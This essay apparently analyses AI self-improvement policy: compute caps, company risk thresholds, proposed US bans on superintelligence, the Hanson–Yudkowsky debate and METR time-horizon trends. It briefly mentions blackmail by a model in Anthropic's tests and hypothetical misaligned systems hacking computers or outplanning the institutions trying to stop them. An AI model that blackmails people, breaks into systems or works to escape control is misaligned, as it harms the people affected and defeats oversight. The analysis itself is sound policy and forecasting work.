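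Limits on research compute would work best if automated researchers can't make up for a shortage of experiments. If they can, a cap on experiments alone would slow them less, and regulators would have to cap the chips that run the researchers too. Even that would help only temporarily. Halving a company's chips halves the number of automated researchers it can run, but one doubling in software efficiency restores the number. At the recent pace that Chan and colleagues estimate, that doubling would take about four and a half months, or somewhat longer if the cap also slowed research. Such a cap would delay most progress in large laboratories, including progress in ordinary scaling. It would not affect research that needs little compute, or trade among agents outside the laboratories.

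AI companies have also set their own limits. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, AI self-improvement would count as a "High" risk if a model helped every researcher as much as a skilled mid-career engineer would, and as "Critical" if AI could fully automate the research. The sign of full automation would be either an AI scientist better than any human or a new generation of models developed in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, at a pace sustained for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had suitable safeguards.

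The second sign would come late. By the time the company confirmed that it had crossed the line, three months at five times the normal speed would have brought 15 months' worth of progress. Milder limits are hard to apply because it can be unclear whether a model has passed them. METR could not say for certain whether Anthropic's July models had passed the company's early warning threshold. A company's own rules also apply only to that company. They could catch a loop inside it or a new method that its own AI discovered, but not an insight from elsewhere or a market of agents that no company controls.

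### Bans on self-improvement and its precursors

Some legislators want to ban recursive self-improvement (RSI). Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Congressman Ro Khanna was planning a Human Control Over AI Act, which would prohibit self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties. In November, Congressman Greg Casar wrote "Ban RSI" on social media, a day after METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that Casar hopes to win Republican support for a "skinny bill" on RSI alone.

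When asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a broader bill he and Sanders introduced in September. Legislators in the United Kingdom have also proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). None of these proposals has become law.

The American bill's definition of superintelligence is unusually broad. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. Most researchers would call such a system AGI. The definition also includes systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a review process in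 place.

The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six of these. According to Reason, the first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the abilities to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these characteristics, including inside a company.

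In principle, a list of abilities applies on every route. The words about easy modification also cover scaffolding better than a training threshold does. In practice, the characteristics differ a great deal in what they would catch:

- Automating AI research is the sign that matters most for the loop. A brain-like system might not show it until it already had the general competence that makes it dangerous.
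- Modifying its own functions describes the old idea of a program that rewrites its code. It might also cover any system that keeps learning after release, though not a language model that writes the training code for a separate successor.
- Hacking, deception and help with weapons are dangers on any route, but a system can have them without being close to general intelligence.
- A network of agents could have all of these abilities although no single member does. Prosecutors would then have to show that the network is one system and find someone who developed or possessed it.

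Reason objects that the bill would criminalise AI already in use, because its sponsors wrote in a press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". That is a fair reading of the text. The sponsors want to pause advanced development, so they partly intend to cover current frontier models. But Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and a ban on possession goes well beyond a pause on the next generation. The ban could apply to a firm that merely keeps using an existing coding agent, and the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations.

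Legislators could narrow the ban by requiring a minimum effect, such as a threefold increase in the speed of research. But that effect would be hard to measure, as METR found at Anthropic, where a true speed-up of either 1.3 or 3 would have been unsurprising. A court could hardly convict anyone on such an uncertain measurement. The bill's vague words "could lead to" are the only part that might cover Byrnes's researchers with their small models, but a prosecutor would have to prove what an unfinished idea would lead to.

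### Policies that depend less on the route

Since nobody knows which route is right, some analysts prefer policies that would help on several. The research organisation RAND recommends a "Freedom of Action" strategy for the United States. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises the strategy in *Import AI 473* (2026). He writes that the government should spend money now to keep its options open, because so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown. The government would build expertise in regulation, develop ways to verify future agreements and prepare plans for emergencies. The strategy also aims to secure American advantage, which could make agreements with rivals harder to reach.

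The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for such policies in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because hospitals, courts and factories change their working methods slowly even when the technology improves quickly. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, arguing that such limits are hard to enforce and leave society dependent on a small number of companies, so a single failure could do great damage.

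Their alternative is resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, so they would put much of the protection into email filters and other defences around the model. Governments could also require reports of AI incidents, protect whistleblowers and help defenders adopt AI, for instance to find security holes before attackers do.

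Most of these measures don't depend on a forecast of how AI will develop. A hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers fail is safer whether the attacker used a language model, a brain-like system or a group of agents. Incident reports can reveal harmful exchanges between agents that testing any single model would miss. Resilience also protects against ordinary criminals and accidents, so money spent on it is not wasted if general intelligence is never developed.

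The main objection is that resilience takes time to build, and Narayanan and Kapoor assume there will be plenty. A country might need three years to build a vaccine plant. Byrnes puts at most two years between the first impressive results of a new method and superintelligence, and if AI progress sped up tenfold, three years of progress would take less than four months. Backups and email filters would also be little use against a system that could outplan every institution trying to stop it.

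Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that speeding up a laboratory's research doesn't make hospitals or factories adopt its products sooner. This is a strong reply to forecasts of sudden economic growth, but a weaker one to forecasts of an intelligence explosion, which requires rapid adoption only inside AI companies. Such adoption has already happened at Anthropic, where AI now writes most of the code. A misaligned system that broke into other people's computers would also not need customers to adopt it.

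Chan and colleagues also worry about speed, but their third priority, preparing society to adapt, overlaps much with resilience. They want governments to write emergency plans, fund medical defences against engineered pathogens and give citizens ways to detect unlawful uses of AI. Because new laws and institutions can take years to create, they propose preparing these now and activating some only when the evidence justifies it.

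The two approaches conflict most sharply over openly released models. Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and open release because these spread defensive tools and prevent dependence on a few firms. They acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control, if one is possible. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, no regulator can recall them. A government that chose openness because it expected slow change therefore could not reverse the decision if change turned out to be fast.

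## What the record of language models shows about the four routes

Choosing between openness and control would be easier if past forecasts showed which view of AI progress to trust. The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky is one of the longest records of such forecasts. Hanson expected many small gains shared across the economy, while Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to put one project far ahead. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review, scored the predictions they made between 2008 and 2013.

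### Scoring Hanson and Yudkowsky

To avoid picking convenient quotations, the reviewer used only the collected debate, a document of about 700 pages, and kept only the predictions on which strong evidence has since emerged. For each one, the reviewer asked whether events would have surprised someone who believed Hanson more than someone who believed Yudkowsky, or the reverse.

| Yudkowsky's position | Verdict in 2023 |
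|---|---|
| A hand-built database of facts is not a promising way to build AI | Yudkowsky clearly right |
| AI will come before computer copies of human brains | Yudkowsky ahead, though both men were very unsure about dates |
| AI systems will not easily share what they have learned | Hanson right |
| Improvements to one AI project will mostly stay with that project | Hanson right |
| Algorithms matter much more than compute | Hanson right |
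| With the right architecture, human knowledge is unimportant | Too unclear to call |
| Perhaps ten insights, or even one or two, separate AI from human level | Depends on the reading, with a lean towards Hanson |

The reviewer thought Hanson did a little better overall, but accepted that a reader who cared a great deal about the question of Cyc could call it a draw. Hanson admired Cyc, a database of hand-entered knowledge, and expected serious AI projects to import its contents, but the leading ones never needed to. One commenter thought Hanson should lose more than one point for this. The commenter argued that if Hanson believed each skill needed its own engineering, he should get little credit for the success of simple networks trained with a lot of compute.

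On compute, Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996. The reviewer's main counterexample is AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Its central ideas were not new, but running it on graphics chips let its makers build a far larger network than they otherwise could have. The compute used in machine-learning training runs then doubled about every six months until 2020.

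Some commenters replied that ideas had been the real bottleneck. They thought researchers in 2008 would have got far with the transformer paper and the hardware of the day, but would have needed many years to invent the transformer if they had been given modern chips instead. Another comment pointed out that between 2012 and 2020, better algorithms cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44, probably more than the price of compute fell. Over the same period, the compute in a single training run grew more than 10,000 times because developers spent so much more. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, which makes it hard to divide the credit between ideas and compute. Hanson clearly wins against the claim that AI could do without large amounts of compute, but less clearly against the claim that a few ideas made the compute worth buying.

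The verdict on sharing drew the sharpest objections. Yudkowsky had argued that two AIs would each store what they learned in forms the other could not interpret. The reviewer pointed out that nearly everyone now uses transformers, and that developers reuse parts of one network in another or even average the numerical weights of two networks. Commenters answered that companies still train most new language models from scratch, and that averaging works only if both networks share the early part of their training. The commenters have a point about networks, but a rival can catch up in other ways. By 2023, for example, hobbyists were training small models on text that GPT-4 had written. This is enough to favour Hanson on the risk that one project pulls far ahead of the rest, at least while the leader lets other people use its best models.

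On human knowledge, Yudkowsky had cited AlphaGo Zero as support. This DeepMind program became superhuman at Go in 2017 without studying any human games. Hanson thought this proved little, because he had always expected narrow tools to manage without such knowledge. The reviewer gave more weight to GPT-4, whose developers trained it on a large share of everything people have written. One of the reviewer's supporting examples is wrong, because OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 learned by playing against itself, not from human games. Later events have supported both men's views, since developers still start with human text but follow it with reinforcement learning that is closer to AlphaGo Zero's training.

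Yudkowsky has also said that GPT-3 confirmed his view that simple designs would work across many fields. The reviewer searched the debate for words such as "car" and "cortex" but could not find a clear version of that prediction. One commenter proposed a simpler score, in which Yudkowsky was right about the generality of AI designs and the early arrival of AI, and Hanson was right about the importance of compute, heavy investment and large projects that sell their output. This breakdown seems more useful than a total. Today's systems are more general than Hanson expected and more expensive than Yudkowsky expected, roughly as the scale-and-data route would suggest.

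### How far evidence should move a belief

A prediction that comes true supports a view only to the extent that rival views made it less likely. The rule is:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if A is true / probability of the evidence if B is true)

Let A be "many small gains plus scale" and B be "a few large insights". Suppose that steady progress has a probability of 0.8 if A is true and 0.3 if B is true. Seeing steady progress then multiplies the odds of A against B by about 2.7. Someone who initially gave each view a 50% chance would now give A about 73%, while someone who initially gave A 10% and B 90% would now give A about 23%. Two people can therefore agree on the evidence and how strongly it favours A, but still disagree about which view is more likely to be right.

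It is easy to count the same evidence more than once. Steady rises on three benchmarks are closer to one observation than to three, because one better model raises all three scores. Counting them as three separate observations would wrongly turn even odds into 95 to 5.

The 0.3 is also much easier to dispute than the 0.8. A person who thinks AGI needs a new insight may still expect language models to improve steadily until somebody finds it. That person would give steady progress a probability of 0.8 on both views, so the ratio is 1 and seeing steady progress doesn't change the odds.

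### Ruthenis and the case for not updating

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about alignment, took a position of this kind in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023). The classic arguments for disaster concern systems that can model the world and plan in it as people do, but with far more processing power. Ruthenis argued that language models may belong to a different class, in which case studying them to learn about AGI would be like studying the hand-written opponents in an old shooting game to learn about language models. Anyone who applies findings about language models to AGI assumes, often without noticing, that the two classes overlap.

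The essay is about alignment, but the same reasoning applies to capability. If language models are not on the path to AGI, their progress is little evidence of how far away AGI is or what it will take.

This position is consistent, but a person who disregards Claude's good behaviour as evidence about AGI also has to disregard the blackmail in Anthropic's tests. The record can also count against the position if it included predictions about language models. Many people who expected AGI to need a missing insight did make such predictions, so it helps to split their view in two. The starting beliefs and probabilities in this table are invented.

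| View | Belief before | Probability of the record up to 2026 | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale and known methods lead to AGI | 40% | 0.8 | 57% |
| AGI needs an insight, and language models stall before they can do research-level work | 30% | 0.1 | 5% |
| AGI needs an insight, but language models master most technical work first | 30% | 0.7 | 38% |

Language models have since proved famous open conjectures, which is strong evidence against the early-stall view. Belief in the insight route as a whole falls from 60% to 43%, and almost all of what remains is in the late-stall view. People who held that view from the beginning have little reason to be less confident now, but anyone who moved to it as the successes accumulated should have lost some confidence along the way.

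A language model that met Byrnes's standard for AGI, by building a huge company without human help, would refute the late-stall view, but too late to help anyone prepare. For an earlier test, people who hold the view would have to predict that language models will fail at something short of AGI, as Byrnes did with independent research. Good candidates now would be choosing a promising research question, or learning a job over several months as a new employee does.

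The other routes can also fail tests before anyone builds AGI:

| Route | What it would lead people to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale and data | Fairly steady gains while inputs keep growing | A long stall despite much more compute |
| Architectural insight | A lasting weakness that more training does not fix | The weakness shrinks from one model to the next |
| Recursive self-improvement | Each doubling of ability comes sooner than the last | The pace stays constant while AI does more and more of the research |
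| Agent scaffolding | Teams complete work that no single agent can do | A single agent with good tools does as well |

### How METR measures progress

The best-known data for such tests come from METR's time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a task takes people, which one can write as

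P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If b were 1, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person just under seven hours, and 10% of the time on tasks that take about six working weeks.

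A horizon of 27 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long an agent works alone. Agents usually finish several times faster. The people METR times are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day. A regular employee might need much less time, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can take over a day or two of somebody's job. Success also varies a lot between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks close to that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

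By 2026 the best models were solving so many of the tasks that METR considered measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, therefore added harder tasks for METR's November update. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. On new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

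Earlier estimates show when the pace changed. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) gives doubling times for several periods. METR (2026) published two more estimates in January, one using its original tasks and one using a revised set.

| Estimate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Long-run trend | 210 days | 3.3 times |
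| Greenblatt | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| Greenblatt | 2025, up to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| METR, original tasks | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| METR, revised tasks | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues, harder tasks | Reported in November 2026 | About 110 days | 10 times |

The periods overlap and the tasks differ, so only large gaps are informative. Progress clearly became faster around 2025, when developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, but it still came in fairly even steps. Greenblatt had thought an eight-hour horizon possible by August 2025, but found no very large jumps, even though several models had by then been trained with far more compute than GPT-4. This pattern fits the scale-and-data route well.

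The table gives less support to recursive self-improvement. If AI's help were shortening each doubling, the doubling time should have kept falling during 2026, but it didn't clearly do so. This seems to conflict with METR's judgement that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, but that judgement was based on comparing unreleased models with a period that ended in October 2025, while the time horizons cover public models. A weak loop would also look much like steady growth at first. The horizons therefore count slightly against a strong loop already under way, and provide little evidence about one that might start later.

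### How solid the trend is

Two reanalyses from late 2026 found different weaknesses in METR's figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how uncertainty in the human times affects the results. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could really be 12 hours or 62. Using stronger professionals for the harder tasks could still affect the doubling time, because those tasks would seem shorter than they are. The data needed to check whether METR did this are not public.

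Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every tenfold increase in task length adds the same difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By METR's figures, the leading models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025. The nearly constant difficulty below that length may therefore have exaggerated their earlier progress but not the tenfold growth since, which is if anything more impressive.

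The larger doubt is whether success on tidy tasks carries over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The scenario *AI 2027* was further off, by factors of 111 and 114.

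If horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months. But Naam reports that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations, which would mean the gap is widening. Four months is a short period, and employees may have given AI harder tasks as the models improved. Even so, people should be cautious about predicting dates from a benchmark trend that runs ahead of useful work. Naam's comparison doesn't contradict the AI Futures Project's finding that research sped up earlier than in *AI 2027*, because AI can save researchers a lot of time without completing long projects alone.

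### Tasks that need judgment

A computer can check in seconds whether a program runs, but finding out whether a research direction was good may take a year. Reinforcement learning works best with quick, clear feedback, so a lasting weakness would be most likely to appear in judgment.

METR's November update included tasks of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

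METR had seen similar problems in individual models. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. On a more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and concentrated on the wrong information. In its November evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found substantial further improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

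A lasting weakness in judgment would support the architectural insight route, particularly if a new way of learning from rare and delayed feedback fixed it. So far the weakness looks more temporary than lasting. A year ago METR placed models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and it now places newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", according to Newsroom America. That is more improvement than one would expect on the late-stall view. But the evidence is only two grades from human judges, and Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

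Weak judgment also limits how fast the loop can go. If people spend 30% of a research project's time choosing directions and interpreting results, and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project goes at most 3.3 times as fast. If they spend 10% of the time on judgment, the limit is 10 times as fast. A strong intelligence explosion therefore requires AI to become good at judgment, which is the hardest part of research to train and measure.

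For agent scaffolding, the important question is whether long projects need long-range ability at all. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) suggests that many projects that take months are bundles of tasks that each take a few weeks. A company can easily split a year of software development among several people, though an hour of debugging is almost impossible to split. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a manager agent might be able to sustain a project of any size by dividing it up and keeping thorough records.

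Cotra doubts that this would fully work. Teams benefit when everybody understands the whole project, and dividing six months of work cleanly enough for people who lack that understanding might take two months. If she is right, scaffolding will be important, but only after single models are good at tasks that take weeks. That fits the evidence so far, since the performance of agent teams has depended heavily on how capable their members are.

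### Changes of mind about dates and about routes

The clearest survey result on the route itself comes from a 2025 panel report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The AAAI surveyed 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. By contrast, Byrnes thought that nearly everyone in AI safety expected language models to be enough.

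Byrnes was guessing, and the two groups may understand the question differently. A researcher who expects AGI to come from language models plus a new kind of memory could still tell the AAAI that scaling alone is unlikely to be enough. The survey therefore counts against the strong form of the scale-and-data view, but it does not distinguish the weak form from the view that AI needs a whole new design. The survey also predates the 2026 results, so the same people might answer differently now.

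Forecasters have mostly changed their minds about dates. On 14 January 2026, Cotra expected the longest time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, more than twice that of a model released two and a half months earlier. The estimate was very uncertain, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, but the model had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks that take people over eight hours. By 5 March, Cotra expected the longest time horizon to exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

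METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to the January forecast than to the March one. But it comes from new and harder tasks, and Cotra's revision was about tasks like the old ones, so the figure doesn't settle which forecast was better. Cotra changed her estimate of how soon language models would reach a given level, not her view of what makes them improve.

The same is largely true of the AI Futures Project. Its forecasters now expect fully automated AI research in 2027, but they had already assumed that this automation would drive progress. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, Davidson also revised his dates more than his view of an intelligence explosion, partly because some of the best new algorithms may appear only if developers keep increasing training compute.

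People change their minds about the route less often, and those who do don't always shorten their timelines. Sutskever moved away from scale as the route, and Drexler moved towards single general models.

Fast progress in language models is a reason to expect AGI sooner if AGI will come from language models, or if they will help people find the missing insight. Someone who expects a separate line of research to find that insight without help from language models has almost no reason to change their forecast because of this progress.
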